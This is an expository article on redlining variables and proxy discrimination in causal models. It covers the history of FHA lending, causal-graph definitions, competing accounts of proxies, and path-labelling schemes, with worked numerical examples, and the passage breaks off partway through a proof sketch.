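# Redlining variables and proxies in causal models of discrimination

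## Background: causal graphs, mediators and the practice of redlining

In causal models of discrimination, a redlining variable is a factor in a decision that transmits the influence of race, sex or a similar characteristic without good justification. The standard example is the postcode on a loan application. If a bank rejects everyone from certain districts, and Black applicants are more likely than white applicants to live there, the bank will reject a larger share of Black applicants without asking anyone about race. Computer scientists and statisticians draw such cases as diagrams of causes and effects, and some mark particular factors as unfair. Many also use the looser term "proxy" for something that stands in for race or sex. Calling a variable unfair is partly a claim about causes and partly a moral judgement, so people who accept the same diagram can still disagree about which variables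 are unfair.

### Redlining in American mortgage lending

A lender redlines when it refuses people credit because of where they live, no matter how sound their finances are. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (June 2023) uses the word in this sense. The word dates from the 1960s, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Redlining*, but the practice was widespread by the 1930s. The federal government made this existing practice national policy through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

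The FHA began work in 1934, insuring mortgages so that banks would lend again after the Depression. Congress had told it to insure only "economically sound" loans. Its staff concluded that no loan could be sound for a house in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, because prices there might fall during the 15 to 20 years of the loan. At the same time, new banking rules encouraged banks to hold FHA-insured mortgages. Federal Reserve History reports that banks originated roughly half of the mortgages the agency insured between 1935 and 1941. The agency's view of a district therefore had considerable influence on private lending too.

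The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* of 1938 rated borrowers and locations separately. The borrower's rating included the household's income and credit record, and the location's rating included the character of the neighbours. For new subdivisions, the agency recommended covenants, binding restrictions on the land, that would run for at least 25 to 30 years and prohibit the occupancy of properties "except by the race for which they are intended". It also wanted schools that "inharmonious racial groups" did not attend in large numbers. A family with a good income could thus be refused because of its neighbours, or because the agency had refused the whole district.

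Katherine Thomas, Wenfei Xu and colleagues have since measured the result nationally by matching more than 100,000 paper loan records from 38 states to the census. Between 1935 and 1947, Black people made up 10 percent of the population but received 2 percent of FHA loans, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US*. Foreign-born people made up just over 9 percent of the population and received 10 percent of the loans. These shares alone cannot separate refusals based on race or district from differences in income, but together with the manual's instructions they leave little doubt that the agency's policy had an effect. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

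The best-known records of the period are maps made by a different agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a temporary body that refinanced struggling borrowers' mortgages. HOLC graded city neighbourhoods from A (green) to D (red), partly by the race and national origin of the residents. Scholars dispute how much harm the maps themselves did. The Chicago Fed's *New Data on Thousands of U.S. Neighborhoods Shows Direct Impact of Redlining* (2022) summarises research on 149 of the mapped cities. The researchers compared narrow strips on either side of the mapped lines, where conditions had been similar beforehand, and found that the worse-graded side had lower home ownership and house values for decades afterwards.

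Two months later the same bank, the Chicago Fed, published *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), which reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Its researchers traced over 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The HOLC had made 90 percent of its loans before it started on the maps, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the FHA avoided core urban neighbourhoods and Black borrowers from the start. In *HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues estimate that racial bias in the mapmaking itself accounts for at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. Researchers also dispute whether private lenders ever saw the maps. NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* gives the view that the HOLC did not release them, while Reaves,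 Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation*, present evidence that a federal board passed copies to the industry.

Some of this conflict may be only apparent, since one group of researchers studied the lending of two agencies in three cities during the 1930s and another studied what became of neighbourhoods over the following half-century. The sceptics about the maps accept that redlining happened but blame the FHA for it. On either account, official policy helped to tie race to address, and a causal model of a loan decision has to represent that tie.

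### The vocabulary of causal graphs

A claim of discrimination is a causal claim. *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues, 2015) points out that anyone who brings such a claim must connect the bad outcome to membership of a group, which means answering a counterfactual question about what would have happened to the same person as a member of another group. The paper illustrates this with Dr. Seuss's Sneetches, who enjoy privileges if they have a star on their bellies. Machines in their world can add or remove stars, so anyone could test the effect of a star by experiment. Researchers can't change a person's race or sex this way, so they have to work from records of past decisions, and they need some explicit model of what caused what.

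The *protected attribute*, written A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or morality forbids certain distinctions. The *decision*, written D, is the outcome whose fairness is in question, such as a loan, a job offer or a risk score, whether a person or a computer model produces it. A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A *directed path* is a route through the graph that follows every arrow forwards. As Chiappa and Isaac (2019) explain in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, A is a potential cause of D if a directed path leads from A to D. A *mediator*, written M, is a variable between A and D on such a path, as in A → M → D.

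Two variables can also be correlated without either affecting the other, because they share a *common cause*. In Chiappa and Isaac's example, age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy their hearts are, so comparing active with inactive people partly means comparing young with old. Suppose that half of a population is young and half is old, and that 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old exercise. Suppose also that 90 percent of the young and 50 percent of the old have healthy hearts, whether they exercise or not. Then 82 percent of people who exercise have healthy hearts, compared with 58 percent of those who don't. Age produces the entire 24-point gap, because exercise has no effect in this example.

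An *intervention* removes that kind of confusion. To intervene on a variable is to set it by hand, written do(X = x), which cuts every arrow pointing into X and leaves the rest of the graph as it was. If some authority made everyone exercise, the population would still be half young and half old, and 70 percent would have healthy hearts. If it stopped everyone from exercising, the figure would again be 70 percent. In symbols, with the sum running over age groups:

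P(healthy | do(exercise)) = Σ P(healthy | exercise, age) × P(age)

The everyday comparison uses P(age | exercise) instead of P(age), so it also reflects the age difference between people who exercise and people who don't. If age is recorded, researchers can compute the effect of an intervention without carrying it out, provided their graph is correct and every other common cause in it is also recorded.

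Race and sex look simpler. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, assume that no arrow points into the protected attribute, because it is inherent in the person. With no arrows to cut, do(A = a) gives the same result as looking at the people for whom A = a, and the difference in approval rates between two groups equals the total effect of A on D along all directed paths. The assumption can mislead when the records are skewed. Bonchi and colleagues describe a credit dataset in which the women happen to have low incomes because of how the data were collected. Women in that dataset would receive fewer loans, but it would be wrong to read the difference as an effect of being a woman.

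### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers usually divide discrimination into two kinds, and Zhang and colleagues build their model on this division. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment explicitly based on the protected attribute, as when a university rejects a qualified applicant because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination is treatment based on an apparently neutral criterion that still puts the protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. An unequal result alone does not make a criterion discriminatory, and the law has its own tests for what counts as a justification. In a graph, direct discrimination corresponds to the single arrow A → D, and indirect discrimination to directed paths through mediators that have no good reason to be in the decision. Zhang and colleagues give redlining as a well-known example of indirect discrimination. The US Federal Reserve,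 in a definition that Federal Reserve History reproduces, classes it as "disparate treatment", the American term closest to direct discrimination, because the lender acts on the race of the area's residents. The Federal Reserve's classification suits the FHA, whose staff marked districts down because of who lived there, while the indirect classification suits a present-day bank that may use postcodes with no thought of race. The causal literature uses "redlining" for a mechanism that needs no racial intent, although the original policy was openly racial.

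### The loan graph

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a small graph of a loan application. It has four variables (race, postcode, income and the loan decision) and three directed paths from race to the loan:

- Race → Postcode → Loan
- Race → Income → Loan
- Race → Loan

The arrow from race to postcode represents the long social history that led Black and white families to live in different places, including the covenants and refusals of the FHA years. The arrow from race to income similarly represents whatever leads some groups to earn less. Postcode and income each have an arrow to the loan because the lender uses both in its decision. A direct arrow from race to the loan belongs in the graph only if the lender treats two applicants with the same postcode and income differently because of their race.

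Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This graph has no arrow between income and postcode, although richer households can afford to live in different districts. An arrow from income to postcode would add a fourth path, Race → Income → Postcode → Loan, which runs through both mediators and would make it harder to say how much of a racial gap was due to either one. The small graph is meant for teaching and does not describe a real credit market.

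Even so, it is enough to show why a lender who never sees race can produce a racial gap. Remove the direct arrow, and suppose for simplicity that the lender decides by postcode alone and that there are two districts, North and South. Within each district every applicant has the same chance of approval, whatever his or her race. The difference between the approval rates of white and Black applicants is then:

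(approval rate in North − approval rate in South) × (share of white applicants living in North − share of Black applicants living in North)

The gap vanishes if the lender approves equally often in both districts, or if the same share of each group lives in each district. Otherwise there is a gap, whether or not the lender knows anyone's race. Keeping race out of the inputs, a policy often called unawareness, therefore removes only the direct arrow. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a computer model trained on past decisions without the protected attribute is free of direct discrimination but still discriminates indirectly.

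The same formula holds for income, with high and low earners in place of North and South. A lender who looks only at income also approves fewer Black applicants wherever Black applicants earn less. Although the two mediators are mathematically alike, Zhang and colleagues treat postcode as the unjustified variable and income as a justified one, because it is reasonable to refuse a loan to someone who earns too little to repay it.

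That verdict on income is open to dispute. Bonchi and colleagues consider a path of the same shape, from sex through income to a loan, and want their method to detect it as discrimination if being a woman is the actual cause of the low income. Zhang and colleagues focus on what a lender may reasonably ask about, while Bonchi and colleagues focus on what caused the low income. More loan records would not resolve this difference, since both groups could accept the same causal graph and the same numbers and still disagree. Chiappa and Isaac write that deciding which paths are fair takes ethical and sociological thought, and that a dataset alone may not be enough to settle it.

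## What makes a variable a proxy

A lender may ask about income but not postcode, and one explanation is that postcode is a proxy for race. "Proxy" has several meanings, though, and a variable can be a proxy in one sense but not another. In a survey of the definitions, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) contrasts two examples. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a link between addresses and race in the population, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a model does with an address. Other authors add conditions about causes or the decision-maker's motives.

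Four cases help to compare the definitions. An employer reads an applicant's first name, which usually reveals the applicant's sex. A lender looks at an applicant's postcode in a city where Black and white households mostly live in different neighbourhoods. A recruiter buys data on applicants' taste in clothes, which differs between men and women. Another employer tests applicants' literacy in a society where Black children have had worse schools than white children.

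### Correlation with the attribute

On the simplest definition, a variable V is a proxy for the protected attribute A if knowing V changes the probability of A:

P(A = a | V = v) ≠ P(A = a)

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses this definition. Its examples are names on a CV, as a single revealing feature, and browsing history, as a set of features that together reveal sex. All four test cases meet the definition, with the first name the strongest proxy and literacy probably the weakest.

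If correlation with race is enough to make a variable a proxy, almost every variable qualifies. Tschantz points out that most variables of interest have at least a weak correlation with race, and that the correlation depends on the population. It could be absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a company markets hiring software worldwide but finds most of its users in Atlanta, it is unclear which population should count. Postcode varies in this way, predicting race well in a segregated city but poorly in a mixed one.

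The correlation also depends on what else the decision-maker knows. The language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant once the country is known. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) includes this dependence in its definition. A variable is a proxy for an attribute if there is some context, described without mentioning either, in which the value of one allows an inference to the other.

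Some authors respond by grading proxies or by setting a stricter standard. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a legal test that compares decision tools by their total "proxy power" and favours the weakest. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a perfect proxy as one where V and A each determine the other. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym. If men and women have separate locker rooms, a person's sex can be inferred from the room and vice versa. An individual locker also reveals sex, but it isn't a perfect proxy because knowing someone's sex doesn't tell you which locker they use. A first name isn't a perfect proxy for the same reason. On this view, the proxy is only the part of the name that indicates male or female, which a model can extract.

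Correlation with race is a reason to look more closely at a variable, but even a strong correlation cannot establish discrimination. The gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a test for it correlates with race. But a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease is relying on something far more closely tied to the disease than race is. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race at all, and that seems right.

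### Causal descent

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy as "nothing more than a descendant of A in the causal graph" that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. Here A is the protected attribute, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by a directed path. In practice, they expect a proxy to be clearly defined, observable and significantly correlated with A, and they believe it should not affect the prediction. Their motive is partly practical, since anyone can change the name on an application but not the applicant's race.

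All four are plausibly descendants of sex or race. Parents choose a name after learning the baby's sex, race has affected where people could live, upbringing gives boys and girls different tastes in clothes, and race has affected whom schools taught to read. The causal half of the definition therefore rules out none of them, and which ones count as proxies depends entirely on how the analyst labels them. Two analysts with the same graph can label postcode and literacy differently without either being wrong about causes.

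Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, object that a proxy need not be a descendant at all. Their example is religion. The religion of a person's parents is a good guide to that person's own, but it is a cause of it and not an effect. The same goes for other effects of the parents' religion. Suppose that it determines both what the applicant believes and what kind of school the applicant attended, and that an employer looks only at the school:

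- Parents' religion → Applicant's religion
- Parents' religion → School → Job offer

Suppose further that half of all applicants have religious parents. Of these applicants, 80 percent are believers and 90 percent went to a faith school. Among the rest, 20 percent are believers and 10 percent went to a faith school. If the employer rejects everyone from a faith school, it rejects 74 percent of believers and 26 percent of non-believers. Yet no directed path leads from the applicant's religion to the job offer. An intervention that made every applicant a believer, or every applicant a non-believer, would not change their schooling, so the employer would reject 50 percent in either case. If we look only for mediators, we therefore find no effect of religion, despite the 48-point gap in rejection rates. We would find none even if the employer had picked the school criterion to keep believers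 out.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, simulate a more extreme case, in which a company hires on education alone and education makes people less religious. The hiring gap between believers and non-believers is total, but the standard measures of direct and indirect effects are all zero. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore add a separate measure for "spurious" paths, which run through a common cause instead of following the arrows from A to the decision. Zero direct and indirect effects are a fair result for their company, which has an acceptable reason for its criterion, but the measures are also zero for the employer who shuts out faith-school pupils.

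A preprint of Chockler and Halpern's paper proposes to fix this by treating every ancestor of a sensitive attribute as sensitive too. The parents' religion then becomes sensitive, which makes the school a descendant of a sensitive variable. But in Zhang and Bareinboim's example, education is an ancestor of religion, so this fix would also rule out using education.

Race can have this problem too, even though causal models usually assume that nothing in the graph causes race or sex. The assumption is reasonable for sex, but a person's race comes from their parents, and often so do their first name and childhood address. A distinctively Black first name is arguably another effect of the parents' background, not an effect of the child's own race. The analyst can restore the directed path by redefining the attribute A as the family's race, but this changes what A means, and the analyst should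 label the graph accordingly.

Chockler and Halpern think their other objection is more serious. A bank might learn from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's software stores the two as separate entries, so changing the entry for religion leaves the holidays unchanged. A regulator who tests the software by switching the applicant's religion will see no change in the decision, even if the software uses the holidays to identify believers.

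Their solution goes back to correlation, but in a narrower form. The regulator first decides which inputs are allowed despite their link with the attribute, salary for instance. The remaining inputs must then add almost no information about the attribute. Writing W for allowed inputs, V for the others, sd(A) for the standard deviation of A and ε for a threshold that the regulator sets, the condition is:

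|P(A = a | W = w) − P(A = a | V = v, W = w)| / sd(A) < ε

The condition must hold for combinations of inputs, because two variables that are uninformative separately can be informative together. Chockler and Halpern give the example of pets. Suppose that half of men and half of women own a pet, and that half of each earn a high salary. Among men, the pet owners are exactly the high earners, while among women, pet ownership and salary are unrelated. Knowing only whether someone owns a pet, or only whether they earn a high salary, doesn't help predict their sex, but a high earner without a pet must be a woman. The test doesn't require a causal graph of how people come to have their religion or pets, but it does require a prior judgement about which variables to allow. Whether literacy passes therefore depends on the regulator's view of it.

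### The source of the predictive power

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination partly by why a variable is useful. A neutral-looking practice qualifies if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. A variable that is useful only for other reasons may still harm the group, but as a side effect.

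A variable is useful to a model if it helps predict the target label Y, the recorded outcome the model learns from, such as whether a past borrower defaulted. Suppose 80 percent of borrowers in one district, North, are white and 80 percent in another, South, are Black. In both districts, 5 percent of white borrowers and 10 percent of Black borrowers default, so the overall default rate is 6 percent in North and 9 percent in South. Postcode predicts default only because it indicates race, and it has no predictive value among borrowers of the same race. Now suppose instead that a large employer in South has closed, and 9 percent of both Black and white borrowers there default, compared with 6 percent of each group in North. A lender who knows only postcodes sees the same two rates as before. On Prince and Schwarcz's definition, postcode is a proxy for race only in the first case.

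Their own main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the model is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. The higher price falls mostly on Black customers, but the model is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included everyone's race.

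First names fit the definition easily. An employer that wants tall staff but has no data on height might turn away applicants with traditionally female names. The names predict height only because they indicate sex, and they would stop being useful if the employer asked for applicants' heights. Clothes are harder to classify. Prince and Schwarcz mention recent clothing purchases as a way to estimate height without relying on sex, whereas Chockler and Halpern give favourite clothes as an example of a proxy for gender. Both can be right, because trouser length helps predict height even among women, while a preference for skirts probably indicates very little about height beyond the fact that the wearer is likely to be a woman.

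Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, draw the distinction as three causal graphs. With their examples filled in, the graphs are:

- Support group ← Gene → Health costs
- Part-time work ← Sex → Careful driving → Insurance claims
- Vocabulary ← Education → Qualifications, together with Education → Religion

In the first graph, an insurer uses membership of a patients' support group to predict health costs. The protected attribute is a gene for Huntington's disease, which causes both the membership and the costs. In the second, an insurer without data on how carefully people drive uses part-time work instead, because women are more likely to work part-time and tend to drive more safely. Both are proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, because the link between the variable and the outcome runs through the protected attribute. In the third,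 an employer judges qualifications by the vocabulary of an application letter. Education improves vocabulary and, by assumption, weakens religious belief, so the employer rejects more believers. This is ordinary indirect discrimination, if it is discrimination at all, because the link between vocabulary and qualifications runs through education rather than religion. Vocabulary would be just as informative among believers alone.

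The variable itself does not cause the outcome in any of the three graphs, but literacy often does. In a job that involves reading, being unable to read makes people perform worse, so the graph is Race → Literacy → Job performance. Literacy still predicts performance among applicants of the same race, so it is not a proxy on this definition, no matter how unjust the history behind the racial difference in literacy. It would be a proxy if the job required no reading and literacy predicted sales only because customers avoided Black staff.

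The definition suggests a statistical test. An auditor fits an equation that includes the suspect variable but not the protected attribute, then adds the attribute and measures how much the variable's weight changes. A large drop suggests that the variable was standing in for the attribute. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied a test of this kind to the prices that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted across zip codes. The usual formula for the uncertainty of the change treats the two equations as independent, although both describe the same fixed list of prices. Huang and Hooker flagged no insurer with that formula, but with a corrected one they found a statistically significant change at all 34, and at 16 of these the change also exceeded their threshold for a substantial one.

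Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration because their data described areas and they had only estimates of the protected attribute. Their equations also model prices, whereas Prince and Schwarcz ask why a variable predicts claims. A price can track race for reasons unrelated to claims. Tschantz warns more generally that if the variable and the attribute predict the outcome equally well, some fitting methods split the weight evenly between them, so each looks like a proxy for the other. The auditor then needs outside knowledge to decide which one is the proxy.

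### Use and intention

Tschantz's framework separates *capacity*, how well a variable can stand in for the attribute, from *use*, whether the variable affects the decision. For example, first names have the capacity to reveal sex, but a lender that keeps them on file may never use them in loan decisions. Weerts and colleagues make the same point about photographs of faces, from which a computer can usually detect skin colour even when its task is something else.

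There are at least two ways to test whether a model uses a variable V. One is to change V and hold every other input fixed. The other is to intervene on V and let its effects spread to other variables, in which case V has no effect only if P(D | do(V = v)) is the same for every v. Kilbertus and colleagues use the second. Weerts and colleagues show the difference with a model for hiring programmers that gives great weight to years of experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing the subject on a CV hardly alters the score. But people who study computing start programming earlier, so intervening on their subject would change their experience and therefore their score.

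A model can also use a variable for different reasons. Tschantz treats Prince and Schwarcz's definition as a case in which the variable's capacity *induces* its use, as when a model relies on postcode because postcode reveals race. He lists further features, such as the model lacking the attribute itself and the decisions being unequal. In his view, no subset of these features is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, but the term becomes more apt as more of them hold. This describes how people use the term fairly well, but it doesn't give auditors a cut-off.

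In the oldest sense of the term, a proxy is intentional. A decision-maker picks a neutral-looking criterion because it will exclude a group that the law protects. Prince and Schwarcz's standard example is redlining by banks and insurers, many of which turned to geography after legislators forbade them to consider race openly. They also cite *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which an employer had dismissed a worker shortly before he became entitled to a pension. The US Supreme Court held that length of service is distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. It added that pension status could still be a proxy for age if an employer targeted workers by pension status on the assumption that they were likely to be older.

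If a proxy is defined by intention, it need not correlate with the protected attribute. A recruiter who rejects everyone who likes bright colours, in the false belief that only women do, is using a proxy that doesn't work. Tschantz notes the awkward result that bigots can "think proxies into existence". But a model trained only to predict defaults can use the link between postcode and race without anyone intending it. A definition based on intention would count liking bright colours as a proxy but not postcode, and a definition based on correlation would do the reverse.

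### Where the definitions part

| Is it a proxy? | First name (for sex) | Postcode (for race) | Taste in clothes (for sex) | Literacy (for race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes, strongly | Yes, in a segregated city | Yes | Weakly |
| Causal descent | If the analyst labels it | If the analyst labels it | If the analyst labels it | If the analyst labels it |
| Source of predictive power | Almost always | Depends on why default rates differ | Yes for style, less so for size | Not if the job requires reading |
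| Capacity and use | If names affect the decision | If addresses affect the decision | If tastes affect the decision | Weakly, if the test affects the decision |
| Intention | If the aim is to avoid women | Yes in deliberate redlining | Yes, even if the belief is false | If the aim is to exclude Black applicants |

The definitions agree on the clearest cases. An employer who discards applications with women's names to avoid hiring women is using a proxy, provided that the analyst accepts the label, and so is a lender who avoids a district because its residents are Black. The definitions start to disagree when nobody intends the exclusion and the variable has some other connection with the outcome, and they disagree most about literacy.

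Suppose that equal numbers of Black and white applicants apply for a job, and that 90 percent of the white applicants and 80 percent of the Black applicants can read. Guessing an applicant's race from a reading test would be right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With the two districts above, and equal numbers of Black and white borrowers, guessing race from postcode would be right 80 percent of the time. Literacy is therefore a poor proxy in the sense of correlation. But an employer who rejects everyone who can't read still rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants, 20 percent compared with 10 percent. If the whole difference in literacy comes from unequal schooling, that inequality accounts for the whole difference in rejections.

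The rejected applicants may have a complaint that the employer has passed on the effect of an earlier injustice, but not that it found out their race. The strength of that complaint depends on how the difference in literacy arose and whether the job requires reading, not on how well literacy predicts race. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022), which draws on structural theories of racism, stretches the term "proxy discrimination" to cover discriminatory effects that arise even when an algorithm has no information about race. That usage includes the complaint about literacy, but it gives two different wrongs the same name. It is clearer to keep "proxy" for a variable that stands in for the attribute, and to ask separately whether a mediator such as literacy is a redlining variable.

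## How a causal graph marks a mediator as unfair

Zhang and colleagues formally define the term "redlining variable". They assume that some variables in a record of past decisions "cannot be objectively justified if used in the decision making process". They call these the redlining attributes and collect them in a set R. They define indirect discrimination as the effect of the protected attribute A on the decision D along all directed paths that include at least one member of R. In the loan graph, R contains only postcode, so only the effect along the path through postcode counts as indirect discrimination.

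Before any calculation, the analyst has to choose which variables go in R, the set of redlining variables. The analyst also sets a threshold above which an effect counts as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the threshold from the law, and they cite a difference of 5 percentage points from British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. The analyst can then use the data to show that postcode lowers the approval rate of Black applicants by, say, 8 points, but has to decide on other grounds whether postcode belongs in R.

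### Labels on variables, paths and arrows

A variable's label applies to every path through that variable. Suppose that a mortgage lender takes the house as security, so its value affects the loan, and that houses are worth less in some districts than in others. This adds the path Race → Postcode → House value → Loan. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, this path is discriminatory because it passes through postcode. But a lender who considers only the house's value doesn't use the postcode itself. The definition of R concerns which variables a decision-maker may use, but the rule also covers paths where the decision-maker doesn't use them.

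Chiappa and Isaac label the whole path instead. In their example, sex affects which university department people apply to, and the department affects their chance of admission. Either link can make the path unfair. Society may have discouraged women from applying to some departments, or the college may have lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer. The same path may also be fair when assessing the college's responsibility but unfair when assessing society's. A path could be only partly fair, but they leave that case aside for simplicity. With path labels, an analyst can accept one path through postcode and reject another.

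A third option is to label individual arrows. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a *bias* as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a *disparity* as a direct or indirect effect that includes at least one bias. They apply this to insurers who refuse customers because of where they live. If using the postcode is unjustified, there is a location bias in insurance, and it produces a racial disparity. If people of some races could not move into certain neighbourhoods, there is also a racial bias in neighbourhoods. That bias alone produces a racial disparity in insurance, even if the insurers have good reason to use postcodes. There is a racial bias in insurance only if the insurers use race itself. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US court held that an employer had no business need to require a high-school diploma. Traag and Waltman describe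 this as a diploma bias that led to a racial disparity in hiring.

Under these definitions, a lender who uses postcodes without justification has a postcode bias, which produces a racial disparity in loans. A redlining variable is then roughly a mediator whose arrow into the decision is a bias.

The three schemes can disagree even among people who share the same moral views. Take a mortgage lender who uses postcode, house value and income, and suppose that everyone accepts the following judgements:

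- The lender may use income and house value but has no good reason to use the postcode itself.
- Covenants and refusals of credit unjustly shaped where Black families live.
- Discrimination by employers unjustly lowered Black applicants' incomes.

Suppose also that the approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants, and that the contributions of the three paths add up to this gap, which they need not do in general. The path labels in the table are based only on the lender's own responsibility.

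| Path | Points of the gap | Label on the variable | Label on the path | Label on the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race → Postcode → Loan | 6 | Discriminatory | Unfair | Disparity |
| Race → Postcode → House value → Loan | 4 | Discriminatory | Fair | Disparity |
| Race → Income → Loan | 10 | Justified | Fair | Disparity |
| Total that counts against the decision | 20 | 10 | 6 | 20 |

The arrow labels produce the highest total because an injustice anywhere on a path makes the outcome unfair. But they also mark three separate biases, and the lender is responsible for only one of them, the arrow from postcode to loan. If the path labels also reflected society's responsibility, all three paths would be unfair and the total would again be 20. An analyst who reports only a total therefore omits how much of the gap the lender is answerable for, which is what a court would most want to know. Traag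 and Waltman similarly argue that a remedy should address the arrow where the bias lies. If the injustice is in pay, changing how lenders treat income will not correct it.

Labeling arrows also has a weakness, because closer study can turn a single arrow into a path. Suppose a study finds an unjustified direct effect of race on loans, and later research traces the whole effect to loan officers' reactions to applicants' accents. The graph changes from Race → Loan to Race → Accent → Loan. The racial bias in loans has become an accent bias, although no applicant's treatment has changed. Traag and Waltman acknowledge that claims of bias are sensitive to such refinements. The refinements don't affect claims of disparity, because the total effect of race remains the same.

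### Two defaults for a mediator without a label

Kilbertus and colleagues use two labels with opposite meanings. One is "proxy", which the analyst may attach to any descendant of A. The other is "resolving variable", which they define as any variable "influenced by A in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". Their example is choice of department in university admissions. A labelled variable *blocks* a path if it lies somewhere between the two ends. The labels lead to two definitions:

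- A variable V exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if V is not itself resolving and at least one directed path from A to V has no resolving variable to block it.
- A variable V exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if V is not itself a proxy and a proxy blocks at least one directed path from A to V.

V is usually the decision but can also be one of the inputs, and Kilbertus and colleagues recommend checking the inputs first. The word "potential" is there because a proxy's influence along one path may cancel its influence along another.

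The first definition takes what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint, which treats every path from A to the decision as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. The second takes the viewpoint they call benevolent, which accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

The difference matters most for a mediator that nobody has labelled. In the earlier example of the employer who rejects applicants who can't read, the graph is Race → Literacy → Job offer. If no one has yet labelled literacy, the sceptic concludes that the job offer exhibits unresolved discrimination, because nothing blocks the path. On the benevolent view there is no discrimination, because the path contains no proxy. The two sides agree on every fact about literacy and differ only on whether the employer must show why it is acceptable, as the sceptic holds, or the applicants must show why it isn't.

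Zhang and colleagues treat any mediator outside R as justified, but they always treat the direct arrow from A to the decision as discrimination. The definition of potential proxy discrimination does not cover that arrow, because a direct path contains no intermediate variable that could be a proxy, so a lender who used race openly would pass. This gap does no harm where Kilbertus and colleagues apply the definition, since their models take proxies and other features as inputs but not A itself. Anyone who uses the definition in another setting needs a separate rule against using A.

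The sceptic is not always the stricter of the two. Suppose that an employer looks only at exam results, and that these depend on the local school:

Race → Postcode → Exam results → Job offer

If postcode is a proxy and exam results are a resolving variable, the sceptic accepts this path, but it is unacceptable on the benevolent view. Other definitions in the literature conflict in the same way. Zhang and colleagues count a path as discriminatory if it contains at least one redlining variable, whereas *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) counts a path as acceptable if at least one of its mediators is an "explaining variable", meaning one that justifies the difference.

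Both rules give odd results because they ignore the order of the variables. Zhang and colleagues' rule counts against the employer who looks only at exam results and never uses a postcode. The opposite rule fails on the path Race → Income → Postcode → Loan, where richer people live in different districts and the lender looks only at the district. Income would justify the whole path, so the rule would excuse a lender who redlined, even though the lender ignored income. To judge the decision-maker, an analyst does better to ask about the last arrow, the one that enters the decision. The analyst can do this with arrow labels, or with path labels if they are applied carefully.

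### Why data cannot settle the verdict

Theorem 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues shows that, even after someone has named the resolving variables, observational criteria cannot in general determine whether a model's predictions exhibit unresolved discrimination, however much data is available. Observational criteria are tests that depend only on how often each combination of attribute, features, outcome and prediction occurs. The proof gives two causal graphs that generate exactly the same data, but the predictions exhibit unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

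The proof uses abstract variables, but it is easier to follow if they stand for something concrete. Let A be race, coded as +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be whether a person repays (+1) or defaults (−1). The two features are savings (X₁) and a credit score (X₂), both on arbitrary scales. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

In the first graph, race affects savings and savings affect repayment:

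- X₁ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is A + 1 with probability σ(2A), and A − 1 otherwise.
- Y = +1 with probability σ(2X₁).
- X₂ = X₁ − A.

In the second graph, race affects repayment directly, repayment affects the credit score, and savings come last:

- Y = +1 with probability σ(2A).
- X₂ follows a normal distribution with mean Y and standard deviation 1.
- X₁ = A + X₂.

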